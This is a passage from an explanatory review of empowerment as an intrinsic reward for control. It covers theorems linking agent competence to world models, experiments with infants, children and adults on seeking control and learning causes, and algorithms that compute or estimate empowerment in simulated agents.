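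The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a maximum failure rate δ, which means that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can use such an agent's choices to estimate any transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

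√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. An observer asks the agent either to press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pulls, or to press a green button and then have it open more than k times. The agent can influence the door only by pulling the lever, so its only decision is which button to press. For k = 6, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times, so the agent should press green. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so it should press red. An observer who sees the agent switch from green to red at k = 7 can infer that the probability is about 0.7. More pulls make the estimate more precise.

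In this bound, greater depth can make up for lower reliability. For a transition with P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent with n = 101. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound is 0.22 at the same depth but falls to 0.07 at n = 1,001. So an agent with even modest success on very long tasks must know a lot about its world. Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent with n = 101 is 0.014, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

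Few real agents meet a guarantee that covers every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, and made them more competent by training them on longer records of random behaviour. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the models that the researchers recovered from the agents' choices were accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly as 1/√n, as the bound would suggest.

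The result does not apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. To be optimal for every goal it could achieve at the next step, the agent has to know which action has the best chance of success, but not what that chance is. It would choose the first of two levers whether they work 70% and 60% of the time or 7% and 6% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can derive a useful bound on a transition probability from such an agent's choices.

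Even the far-sighted agent need not have a full causal model. Suppose the state of the world has two parts, X and Y, and X affects Y within a single time step. Richens and colleagues note that almost any transition probabilities would fit equally well if Y affected X instead. The agent can plan perfectly for every goal without knowing whether X affects Y or Y affects X. They conclude that coping with changes to the world requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world.

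### Weaker assumptions

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an agent that sometimes acts at random must still learn its environment if its failure rate is below one half. He also extends the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes, and proves a version that requires competence at far fewer goals.

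Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the guarantee for every goal with a limit on the agent's average regret over a set of test goals. His bound on the average error has one part that shrinks as goals get deeper and another that is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink with depth. He also specifies what kind of causal knowledge the agent must have. If its choices of action are genuine interventions, the transition probabilities describe what each of its actions would do in each state. As in the earlier theorem, they don't describe how parts of the same state affect each other.

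They also do not settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Compare the switch that a coin toss reverses on some mornings with a lamp that a coin toss turns on or off each morning regardless of the switch. In both cases, an agent that gets one try a day will find that "up" lights the lamp half the time and so does "down", so no amount of knowledge about these results can distinguish the two cases. Suppose that today the switch was up and the lamp lit. If the switch had been down, the lamp would have stayed dark in the first case but lit anyway in the second.

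Nayebi proves that an agent that can't see everything must also remember things. Suppose that on one morning the agent puts the reversible switch up and the lamp lights, then puts it down and the lamp goes dark. On another morning, "down" lights the lamp and "up" then turns it off. Both sequences end with a dark lamp, so an agent that remembered only the darkness would have to make the same bet each time on whether "down" lights the lamp, and it would lose one of the bets.

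These conclusions depend on the tests used, because doing well at a set of tasks requires only the distinctions that matter for those tasks. For example, a bet on whether something is more likely than not reveals only which side of 50% its probability lies on, and Nayebi gives an example in which a perfect bettor's choices never reveal the probability itself. To recover it, the observer has to offer bets against lotteries with various known odds.

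The least demanding case is an agent with a single fixed reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an observer learns about a world's transition probabilities from seeing the best policy for it. The observer starts out knowing nothing about those probabilities. If the world has n states (n no longer stands for depth) and m actions, the observer learns exactly n log₂ m bits, for any reward that makes some states worth more than others.

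The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the names of two actions in a state turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is. If all worlds are initially equally likely, each of the mⁿ possible policies is therefore equally likely to be best, so learning which one is best provides n log₂ m bits of information about the world.

For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, this comes to about 46 bits. Such a world has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy leaves most of the information about them undetermined. The result also holds for agents that care only about the next step, if they may start in any state. This is compatible with the theorem about myopic agents. Learning that one lever is better than another rules out half the possible worlds, which is 1 bit, but leaves each lever's success rate almost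 entirely unknown.

Harwood and colleagues assume that the agent is exactly optimal, sees the whole state, has no memory and never acts at random. The figure also depends on what the observer knows at the start. An observer who already knew that "left" usually moves the agent left would learn less from seeing its policy.

### Whether an agent that seeks control meets the conditions

Neither the theorem about shifts nor the theorem about goals applies to an agent that seeks states with high true empowerment, because it has one objective in one world. Suppose it has learned to walk to the four-position dimmer and stay there. Its reward doesn't depend on what it would do if somebody rewired the dimmer, so it doesn't need to cope with shifts. It also doesn't need to produce any particular brightness, let alone a long sequence of them, so it would get the same reward if it had the scale backwards.

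Harwood and colleagues' theorem comes closer, because it requires only one reward. But they fix the value of each state in advance, whereas a state's empowerment depends on the transition probabilities themselves. Part of their proof would carry over to one-step empowerment, since renaming the actions in a state doesn't change how much control they give. Showing that there is almost always only one best policy would need a new argument. Even if the theorem held for empowerment, an observer might learn little more from the policy than how to reach the dimmer.

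Achievable control fits the theorems better. An agent that can reliably bring about whatever outcome it chooses takes goals as input, like the agents that Richens and colleagues study. How well the theorems apply depends on what counts as an outcome. If the agent only has to reach a chosen state eventually, it needs no knowledge, because in the worlds the theorems cover, an agent that acts at random will reach every state sooner or later. If it has to get there in one step, it needs only a ranking of its actions. It needs an accurate world model when it has to compare many-step plans whose outcomes are uncertain.

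An agent with enough control to achieve goals of that kind would have to know, quite accurately, what each of its actions does in each state. This is the best support the theorems give for the claim that control brings causal knowledge. Such an agent would know more than a trial-and-error learner, which might know only that certain actions work. But it might still not know how the things it controls are connected.

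### A chain and a fork

An invented example shows how extensive this ignorance can be. A room contains a wall switch (A), a lamp (X) and a fan (Y), each either on or off. In one version, the switch powers the lamp, and a light sensor runs the fan whenever the lamp is on, forming a chain, A → X → Y. In another, the switch powers the lamp and the fan separately, forming a fork, X ← A → Y. Every effect copies its cause perfectly, and the agent sees the lamp and the fan once they have settled.

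If the agent can use only the wall switch, the two rooms behave identically. "On" turns on both the lamp and the fan, and "off" turns off both. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment in either room. It can know every transition probability and achieve every goal the switch allows without knowing which room it is in. Watching for a delay wouldn't help, because a fan with its own connection to the switch may be slow to start.

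The difference matters when somebody else intervenes. If a visitor lights the lamp from a battery while the switch is off, the fan starts in the chain and stays still in the fork. An agent with the robustness that Richens and Everitt require would predict this correctly in either room, but one that has only used the switch can't, because its experience fits both rooms.

If the agent can also use the battery, it can turn the lamp on or off regardless of the switch. In the chain the fan always follows the lamp, so there are still only two outcomes and empowerment remains 1 bit. In the fork the agent can control the lamp with the battery and the fan with the switch, which gives four outcomes, or 2 bits. The agent can find out which room it is in by turning the switch off and the lamp on, then seeing whether the fan starts. Here Gopnik's two processes do go together, because the same experiment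 reveals both the causal structure and how much control the agent has.

An agent can learn causal structure through control only as far as its available actions allow, and with just the switch and the battery it still can't distinguish every structure. In a third version of the room, the switch powers the fan, and a small generator on the fan lights the lamp (A → Y → X). With the switch and the battery, the agent gets the same four outcomes as in the fork. To tell these two rooms apart, it has to be able to turn the fan by hand and see whether the lamp lights.

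| What the agent can set | Chain (A → X → Y) | Fork (X ← A → Y) | Reversed chain (A → Y → X) | What experiments can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Nothing about which room it is |
| Switch and lamp | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits | Whether it is the chain |
| Switch, lamp and fan | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | Which of the three it is |

Once the agent can set all three, it can identify any of the rooms, but it also has 2 bits of empowerment in every room because it can set the lamp and the fan directly. The wiring no longer affects how much control it has, so a reward for control gives it no reason to learn the wiring.

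## Experiments with infants, children and adults

Theorems about what capable agents must know don't settle whether people want control for its own sake, or whether wanting it helps them learn what causes what. Psychologists have studied both questions, starting with babies a few months old. Their evidence is hard to interpret because control nearly always brings some other benefit. A baby who can move a mobile also gets to watch it move, and an adult who can work a machine can also make what the experimenter asks for.

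### Babies and mobiles

In the best-known experiments, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies as young as three months began to kick more. In related studies, babies could move a mobile or switch on a pattern of lights by turning their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow. Gopnik emphasises that the babies varied their movements instead of settling on one that worked. They also kept going after they had stopped looking at the mobile or the lights, apart from a brief glance to check that the movement was still working. Rovee-Collier wrote in 1979 that control "seems to have become the reward".

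Reward alone can explain the rise in kicking. If a baby likes to see the mobile move, each successful kick brings some pleasure and makes another kick more likely, even if the baby has no idea that kicking causes the movement. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues built a simulated "babybot" on this principle, and its movements increased in the same way. Both *Making the World Behave*, a review of the mobile experiments, and *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* acknowledge that an agent with no model of cause and effect can reproduce the rise.

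In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) simulated a similar reward learner with four limbs. Each limb starts with a 20% chance of moving at every half-second step. If the mobile swings after a limb moves, that limb's chance of moving goes up by 1%, and if not, it goes down by 0.5%. This rule is enough to make the limb connected to the mobile move more and more.

This account doesn't explain why babies in a 1972 study by the psychologist J. S. Watson smiled and cooed when their own movements consistently produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. Both groups had the same thing to look at, so the sight alone can't explain the difference. The babies who smiled may have enjoyed either having control or being able to predict the event.

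Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, used motion sensors to study babies with the mobile again. According to Cosmos magazine, the mobile stayed still in the first of four phases, moved by itself in the second, moved when the baby kicked in the third, and stayed still again in the fourth. The babies moved both feet about equally when they had no control, and favoured the foot with the ribbon when they did. In an article on Florida Atlantic University's website, the researchers report that babies moved less when the mobile moved without them than when it hung still. They conclude that babies don't kick merely because a moving mobile excites them.

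The babies also repeatedly stopped kicking, waited for the mobile to come to rest and then started again. In an account from Florida Atlantic University, Sloan argues that babies who were only responding to the mobile's motion would have kicked more.

One would expect a baby testing its influence to pause, because if it never stopped kicking, it couldn't tell whether the mobile would have moved anyway. Pausing also raises effective empowerment. If the mobile moves exactly when the baby kicks, this measure is highest when the baby kicks half the time.

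But a baby who likes the movement and finds kicking tiring would behave in much the same way. This baby can lie back and watch while the mobile is still swinging, or moving by itself, and has a reason to kick only once it stops. Sloan and Kelso's argument counts against the idea that seeing motion triggers kicking, but not against the idea that babies make the effort to kick in order to see motion.

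After the researchers freed the foot, the babies kept kicking at the highest rate they had reached while it was tied, and some became visibly frustrated. In other experiments the rate has climbed further before it fell, a pattern known as an extinction burst. Xu and Triesch argue that a simple reward learner can't produce a burst, because once the rewards stop, its kicking should only decline. They also cite an EEG study of babies aged three to four and a half months. Some showed a brain response associated with surprise about 200 to 350 milliseconds after a movement that no longer had its effect, and only those babies showed a pronounced burst.

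The burst is good evidence that babies expect their movements to have an effect. It is weaker evidence that they want control, since people also press a vending machine's button harder when it fails to deliver, and they want the snack rather than control. Xu and Triesch's own model produces a burst only after they add a term that makes the simulated baby repeat actions with surprising results. They set the weight of this term by searching for the value that best matched Rovee-Collier's data.

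Xu and Triesch's most useful contribution is a proposed experiment in which the mobile moves by itself and *stops* when the baby moves one particular limb. In their simulations, the reward learner moves that limb less and the others more, while their causal model, which detects any difference an action makes to the outcome, moves it more. Stopping a mobile takes as much control as starting one, so a baby who valued control should be interested in that limb, while a baby who liked watching the mobile should keep the limb still. They leave the experiment with real babies to future work.

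They also simulate a case in which moving a limb makes the mobile's behaviour more varied, and find that a measure of "controllability" fails to detect the influence. Their measure gives moving and keeping still equal weight even if the baby rarely moves, so it can be zero or negative when the rarer action has more varied results. Empowerment doesn't have this problem because it is based on mutual information, which weights each action by how often it occurs and is positive whenever the two actions lead to different distributions of outcomes.

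Whatever motivates the babies, their learning seems narrow. A baby who keeps kicking with a foot that isn't tied to the ribbon has learned that kicking moves the mobile, but shows no sign of knowing that the ribbon mattered.

### Toddlers who watch other people

Towards their first birthday, babies begin to experiment with objects. Jean Piaget described how they vary their actions on an object to produce different results, and he considered this a forerunner of causal understanding. But he believed that children lack genuine causal understanding until well into their school years. Gopnik thinks it develops earlier, and her best evidence comes from an experiment she published with Andrew Meltzoff and Anna Waismeyer in 2012.

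Yiu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24-month-olds watched a hand push a toy car against one of two blocks. A light came on when the car hit block A but not when it hit block B. When asked to make the light come on, the toddlers pushed the car against A. Other toddlers saw the car roll into the blocks by itself, with the same effect on the light. They looked towards the light when the car moved, so they had apparently learned to predict it, but they didn't push the car to turn it on. Yiu and colleagues report that children begin to draw causal conclusions from such correlations only around age four.

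The toddlers in the second group had a world model that could predict the light, but they didn't use it to act. This result supports Gopnik's view that people first understand causes through actions and only later extend that understanding to events in which nobody acts.

It is less clear that the result involves seeking control. The toddlers who succeeded had been watching somebody else's actions, so they had no correlation between their own actions and the light to notice. Yiu and colleagues answer that even babies map other people's actions onto their own, and so could recognise someone else's control as something they might have themselves. A simpler explanation, based on reward, is that toddlers have learned that copying adults tends to bring rewards. They could copy what the hand did, but when the car moved by itself they had to work out that they could push it. The toddlers didn't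 copy indiscriminately, since they chose the block that worked, but choosing the action that had an interesting result doesn't require a wish for control either.

Yiu and colleagues suggest that four-year-olds can learn from correlations alone because of what they learned earlier by acting. The order in which the two abilities appear is compatible with this explanation, but also with the abilities maturing separately.

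### Star machines that do and don't respond

The experiments with babies and toddlers were not designed to measure empowerment. Yiu and colleagues designed two experiments that come closer, by separating variety from predictability. The first had 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. They watched a narrator on a screen put stars into three machines, each with a large, a medium and a small slot, and saw three results for every slot:

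- The "controllable and variable" machine made a large star from the large slot, a medium one from the medium slot and a small one from the small slot.
- The "purely controllable" machine made the same size of star from every slot. Some participants saw it make only large stars, and the others saw it make only medium ones.
- The "purely variable" machine made all three sizes at random.

The choice of slot carries log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of information about the size of the star in the controllable and variable machine. It carries 0 bits in both the random machine and the machine that Yiu and colleagues call purely controllable. The purely controllable machine is predictable, but its user can't influence the size of the star by choosing a slot. For participants who saw it make only medium stars, the machine didn't change the size at all, because the stars that went in were also medium.

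Yiu and colleagues introduce the experiment by comparing a dimmer with an on-off switch and with a dial that behaves like a wheel of fortune. The switch gives 1 bit of empowerment, but the corresponding machine in the experiment gives none. The experiment can therefore show whether people prefer some control to no control, but not whether they prefer more control to less.

After the demonstration, each machine gained an extra-small slot. Participants then had to make an extra-small star, three hats in each of three sizes, a bright light bulb and a dim one. They had never seen the machines make hats or bulbs, so they had to assume that the slots would work the same way. For the bulbs, they also had to apply the pattern for size to brightness.

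| Task | Success if choosing at random | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small star | 33% | 46% | 81% |
| Nine hats (average) | 22% | 56% | 87% |
| Bright bulb, if the constant machine made large stars | 42% | 72% | 77% |
| Bright bulb, if it made medium stars | 8% | 58% | 70% |
| Dim bulb | 17% | 48% | 69% |

Both groups did better than chance on every task, but the chance levels for the hats and bulbs are low because they assume that participants pick from all twelve slots at random. A child who chose a machine arbitrarily, then used the large slot for anything large or bright and the small slot for anything small or dim, would get 44% of the hats right, a third of the dim bulbs, and two-thirds of the bright bulbs in the easier version. The children's 72% in that version is only slightly better. Their results on the other tasks do suggest that many of them had learned how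 the machines differed, but this evidence is weaker than the comparison with random choice implies.

Participants used the random machine least. Children used it for only 23% of the hats and adults for 8%, although it could have made any of them. Yiu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for control, and participants did want a machine that would make what they needed. But the experimenters had told them what to make. Anyone who wants to make a small hat has a reason to use the one machine that reliably makes small things, whether or not they care about control in general.

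Large hats would have been a better test for the participants whose constant machine made large stars. Two machines would then have reliably made a large hat, and only someone who valued a choice of sizes would have had a reason to prefer the machine that offered it. Yiu and colleagues don't report this comparison separately. When they compare the machines that people used for bright bulbs, they combine participants who had two reliable machines with those who had one.

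The second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, tested whether people notice which feature of an object they can control. It used two machines with three slots each. The slot determined a star's size on one machine and its brightness on the other, while the remaining feature varied at random. This time the participants operated the machines themselves, but they had to put 18 stars into the six slots, three at a time, with no more than three in any slot, so everyone saw the same amount of evidence about every slot.

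When children and adults had to make an extra-large star, 46% of children and 63% of adults chose the right slot, compared with 13% by chance. For an extra-bright star, the figures were 42% and 70%. With hats and light bulbs, 53–59% of children and 58–77% of adults chose the right slot, compared with 17% by chance. When asked which machine they would keep to "make bigger things", 73% of children and 80% of adults picked the one that controlled size. When asked about making brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults picked the one that controlled brightness.

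These results are good evidence of causal learning, since people had to ignore a visibly changing feature that their choices didn't affect. But they can't show that people seek empowerment. The slot carries 1.58 bits of information in either machine, so someone who wanted as much control as possible would have no preference between them. The participants wanted a particular kind of control for a purpose given by the question, which is closer to achievable control.

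### Choosing a machine to play with

At the end of the first experiment, Yiu and colleagues asked participants to choose one machine to keep for work, "to make new things", and one that would give them more things to play with. They did not request a particular product.

Yiu and colleagues report that 75% of adults chose the controllable and variable machine for work and that 66.7% chose the random one. Both figures can't be right, as each adult chose only one machine. The test statistic they report for the random machine, −6.20, corresponds to 8 adults out of 120, or 6.67%, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. Their other percentages and test statistics imply the following numbers of people:

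| Machine | Bits from slot to size | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable and variable | 1.58 | 39 | 25 | 90 | 71 |
| Purely controllable | 0 | 25 | 27 | 22 | 25 |
| Purely variable | 0 | 16 | 28 | 8 | 24 |

Adults preferred the machine with 1.58 bits for both work and play, though less strongly for play. Nearly half the children chose it for work, but their choices for play were split almost evenly among the three machines.

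This fits poorly with the idea that children are driven by empowerment. An intrinsic reward should matter most in play, which is the only case in these two experiments where children chose a machine without having a task to do. With 80 children, the true share who prefer the controllable and variable machine for play could plausibly be between about a fifth and two-fifths. That range allows a weak preference, but not one as strong as the adults' 59%.

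Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, and note that children also used the random machine more than adults did in the earlier tasks. They acknowledge that children's answers may simply be noisier, but noise can't be the whole explanation, because the same children chose differently when the question was about work. Novelty fits better than information gain, since a random machine, like the noisy TV, soon offers nothing more to learn.

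The wording may also have affected the results. A child who wants "more things to play with" is thinking about the toys, so a machine that produces assorted toys will satisfy that child whether or not anyone can control it. A clearer test would leave children alone with the machines and record how long they spent with each.

### Exploring without a set task

Brändle and colleagues (2023) studied freer exploration in adults playing a video game where players make new objects from ones they already have. According to Yiu and colleagues, the study measured empowerment by whether players made objects that would be useful for creating further objects, and this measure described their exploration well. It is a reasonable measure in a game without chance, where empowerment depends only on how many distinguishable outcomes a player can reach.

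Du and colleagues (2023), including Gopnik, compared how people and artificial agents explored Crafter, a simple game in the style of Minecraft. Yiu and colleagues report that empowerment also characterised children's exploration in this work. They also cite Melnikoff and colleagues (2022), who linked empowerment to "flow", the feeling of being absorbed in an activity.

In games of this kind, the choices that increase empowerment also help the player succeed. A player who only wants to discover as many objects as possible would still prefer objects that lead to others, so this preference doesn't show that players seek empowerment. The findings also cover only what people choose to do, while Gopnik's argument also requires that they learn causes as a result.

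### Control and accuracy

In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Dai and Gopnik (2025) scored people's exploration on entropy, empowerment and information gain, then tested what each person had learned. Entropy measured how evenly people spread their exploration over the possibilities.

In Dai and Gopnik's first experiment, 41 adults (they report recruiting 40) had up to ten minutes to work out a hidden rule by combining coloured objects in a virtual pot. They started with four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a quantity from one to five. The rule was that the object with the larger quantity takes on the colour of the one with the smaller. Combinations that satisfied the rule produced a new object, which the player could use in later combinations, while other combinations produced nothing. Afterwards the players answered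 twelve multiple-choice questions about combinations of objects that they hadn't seen together.

The second experiment used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up for objects with certain hidden properties. Forty adults played 18 games of 30 trials. In each trial they built an object by choosing features such as colour, shape and texture, and saw whether the detector lit up. One, two or all three of these dimensions mattered, depending on the game. The detector lit up 80% of the time if all the relevant features were right and 20% of the time otherwise. At the end of each game, players said which features they thought defined a blicket.

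Dai and Gopnik report their results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that a higher score on a measure goes with a higher chance of choosing an action or of answering correctly. The ratios below are for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between scores. An asterisk marks ratios that are not statistically significant.

| Measure | Choices, first experiment | Accuracy, first experiment | Choices, second experiment | Accuracy, second experiment |
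|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 2.10 |
| Information gain | 1.12 | 0.94* | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Entropy | 1.10 | 0.99* | 0.87 | 0.97* |

Empowerment was the best predictor of what people tried in both experiments, and people were especially likely to choose combinations or objects that scored highly on both empowerment and information gain. Empowerment was also the only measure that predicted accuracy in both experiments. Entropy never predicted accuracy, so trying a bit of everything didn't help people find the rule. Of all the experiments with people, these most directly support the claim that seeking control helps in learning causes.

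The support from the first experiment is fragile. The odds ratio of 1.41 is significant on its own (p = .012), but the three measures together did not predict accuracy significantly better than no measures (p = .084). The effect would also be small. Dai and Gopnik's model implies that a typical player answered about 9.0 of the twelve questions correctly, and that a player one standard deviation higher in empowerment answered about 9.7.

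The first experiment also does not show that control matters more than information, because its measure of "information gain" was really a measure of novelty. Dai and Gopnik calculated it from how often a player had already tried something, using the formula log(1 + N)/N for N tries. This gives 0.69 for something tried once and 0.24 for something tried ten times. A new combination gets the same score whether the player has no idea what will happen or is already certain. In the second experiment, they calculated how much each result should reduce a player's uncertainty about which features mattered. This proper measure of information gain did predict accuracy, with an odds ratio of 1.66. For someone who would otherwise be right 40% of the time, that ratio means being right 53% of the time, while the ratio of 2.10 for empowerment means 58%.

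A more serious problem is that knowledge may have raised people's empowerment scores, instead of the other way round. In the first experiment, a player who has worked out the rule can make more successful combinations, and each success adds another object to work with. This player will score well on both empowerment and the test, even if control played no part in finding the rule.

The same could have happened with the blicket detector. At best, a player can choose between an 80% and a 20% chance of lighting it, so the detector's true empowerment is about 0.28 bits for every player. Differences between players' scores must therefore come from what they did or had seen. Dai and Gopnik give the general formula for empowerment but don't explain how they estimated its probabilities for each player. If they used each player's own results, someone who had already found the right features would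 tend to get a higher score. That would support Gopnik's first conclusion, that causal knowledge brings control, but leave the second untested.

People who reason well might also choose better experiments and answer more questions correctly. With about 40 participants in each experiment and no random assignment, the data can't rule this out. A follow-up experiment could help by giving some players a sequence of trials with high empowerment and others one with low empowerment but the same information gain, then asking both groups the same questions. Because the experimenters would choose the trials, what the players already knew couldn't explain either group's scores.

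Dai and Gopnik point out that their players weren't exploring purely for its own sake. The instructions told players to discover the rule, and they could earn a bonus of up to $1 in the first experiment and $1.50 in the second. Dai and Gopnik suggest repeating the work as free play, with few instructions and no payment for performance. The children with the star machines showed no preference for control under those conditions.

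## Simulated agents rewarded only for control

The people in these experiments nearly always had another reason to want control, such as a task or a payment. A programmer can remove those reasons by building a simulated agent whose only reward is empowerment. What such an agent learns depends partly on how it computes that reward. The oldest methods need a model of what the agent's actions do before they can calculate its empowerment, while newer ones estimate it from experience.

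### Computing control from a known model

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm calculates empowerment when the agent already knows how likely each outcome is after each action. Suppose a lamp has three buttons. "On" always lights it, "off" always darkens it, and "random" does either with equal probability. The algorithm looks for the mix of button presses that sends the most information to the lamp:

1. Give every action the same probability. (Other starting values also work, but an action that starts at zero stays there.)
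2. For each action a, work out how far its results differ from the average results: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)], summed over the outcomes s′.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average value of d stops rising. That average is the empowerment.

When the three buttons are pressed with equal probability, the lamp is lit half the time. "On" always lights it and "off" never does, so d is 1 bit for each. "Random" lights it half the time, the same as the average, so its d is 0. Step 3 therefore doubles the weights of "on" and "off" and leaves the weight of "random" unchanged.

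| Round | "On" | "Off" | "Random" | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 bits |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.80 bits |
| 2 | 44% | 44% | 11% | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.94 bits |
| 4 | 48% | 48% | 3% | 0.97 bits |

The estimate approaches 1 bit, the value of an ordinary switch, as the useless button drops out. (Salge and colleagues write the multiplier in step 3 as exp(d), which is the right form if d is in natural units instead of bits.)

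The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon, because the algorithm treats every sequence of actions as a separate action. Five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences. The number of possible states can be a worse problem. A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 121 digits, and the algorithm has to go through them all.

For continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, researchers usually assume that small actions have roughly linear effects and that the noise follows a bell curve. The agent's influence then divides into separate channels, and a procedure called water-filling allots a limited amount of power among them, starting with the strongest. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies this method after choosing which parts of the future state should count, and adds sensor noise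 to keep empowerment finite. *C-STEP* (2026) deals with agents whose actions have no random effects. Adding the same small amount of noise everywhere changes every state's empowerment by the same constant, so the states with the most empowerment are those from which the outcomes can spread most widely.

All these calculations start from a model. The classical empowerment controller in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) takes a model of the dynamics, the current state and the horizon as inputs. It computes the empowerment of that state, acts in the direction that increases empowerment fastest, and repeats.

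The agent's model can be very local. In a 10-by-10 maze described by Salge and colleagues, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares in five steps. The squares with the highest values also tend to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, so an agent that models only what lies within five steps can find a central position. Similarly, a controller with a model of how a pendulum responds to its motor will often swing it upright and balance it there. Salge and colleagues point out that this model needs to cover the dynamics only near the pendulum's path. If the motor is strong enough, the controller may leave the pendulum hanging, because it can force it from there into all the relevant positions.

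The model these methods require is causal only in that it gives the results of the agent's own interventions. For the room with the wall switch, the lamp and the fan, it needs to include what the switch does but not how the room is wired. The algorithm doesn't learn this model itself, so somebody has to supply the probabilities or a separate method has to learn them.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

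Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, estimated empowerment without a model that predicts outcomes. Because mutual information is symmetric, they could measure how well actions can be inferred from outcomes instead of how well outcomes can be predicted from actions. They trained a neural network, the decoder, to infer what the agent did from the states before and after.

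The decoder assigns a probability q to each possible action. For an agent in state s,

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(A | s, S′).

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound: it never exceeds the true mutual information and equals it when the decoder's probabilities are correct. If the dial's four positions are used equally often, H(A) is 2 bits. An untrained decoder that gives each position a probability of 25% scores log₂ 0.25, or −2, so the bound is 0 bits. A decoder that always puts 90% on the right position scores −0.15, which gives 1.85 bits, and one that puts 100% on it gives 2 bits. Training the decoder therefore raises the estimate towards the true value, and a poor decoder makes the agent look less powerful than it is.

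To find empowerment, the agent also has to find the best mix of actions. Mohamed and Rezende's method alternates between training the decoder on records of what the agent did and what followed, and shifting the mix towards action sequences that the decoder can easily identify. This is Blahut–Arimoto with learned estimates in place of known probabilities. In the example of the lamp with three buttons, when the lamp is lit, a perfect decoder would give "on" a probability of two-thirds and "random" one-third. In its simplest form, the update then sets the mix to 40% "on", 40% "off" and 20% "random", as in the first round of the table. Another network learns to estimate a state's empowerment directly, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the whole procedure in every state.

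Mohamed and Rezende checked the method in worlds of at most 400 states, small enough that they could also compute exact values. Their networks received only images of 20 by 20 pixels. Both the estimates and the exact values were highest in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped one, and near the doors when there were two rooms. In the world with two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values but an R² of 0.90. This suggests that the order of the positions was right but the amounts were somewhat off, as they might be with a lower bound; an agent that only has to choose the better of two places needs just the order.

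They then tried worlds too large for the exact method. When an agent had to find a key and open a door, its empowerment was highest near the key at first, and near the door once it had the key. In a maze filling with lava, an agent kept itself safe by building a wall across the entrance to a corridor. Another learned to escape from a predator. The agents' only reward was empowerment, estimated over five steps.

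The decoder may capture much less causal structure than the agents' behaviour around keys and lava suggests, because one visible effect of each action can be enough to identify the action. In the room with the switch, the lamp and the fan, the decoder can infer how the agent set the switch from the lamp alone. It then reaches the full 1 bit even if it ignores the fan, so it might not learn that the switch affects the fan, let alone whether the lamp's light does. A forward model, which predicts the outcome from the action, would at least have to predict what the fan will do.

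An agent may still need a forward model to choose its actions. In these experiments, the agent took the action that led to the highest expected empowerment. To calculate this, it had to know, or be able to sample, where each action would lead. Mohamed and Rezende note that it could instead learn which actions to take by trial and error, using standard methods such as Q-learning with empowerment as the reward.

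The data can also mislead the decoder. If the agent draws its actions at random from a mix that depends only on what it can see, its experience consists of proper interventions, but records of ordinary behaviour may not. A decoder trained on the doctor's records, without the severity of each case, would learn that patients who failed to recover had probably received the drug, and would greatly overstate the doctor's control over recovery.

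*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses recorded behaviour of this kind. It tests a learned estimator, EELMA, against a simpler calculation that counts how often each action in each state led to each later state and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Both estimate effective empowerment, which is how much information the agent's actual actions carry about later states. The records are the right data for that purpose, but if a hidden circumstance influenced both the action and the result, the count will include its influence too.

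### Why unexplored places look worthless

An agent that has to learn its model while it seeks empowerment faces a circular problem. It can't tell how much control a place offers until it has tried some actions there, but it has no reason to go there unless it already expects to have control there.

An agent that has three actions and starts with a uniform prior considers every outcome of an untried action equally likely. In a place where it has tried nothing, it therefore predicts the same results for all three actions. Knowing the action would not reduce its uncertainty about the outcome, so its estimated empowerment there is 0 bits, however much control the place really offers. In a familiar corner where the three actions reliably lead to three different results, the estimate is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so an agent that maximises estimated empowerment will stay there.

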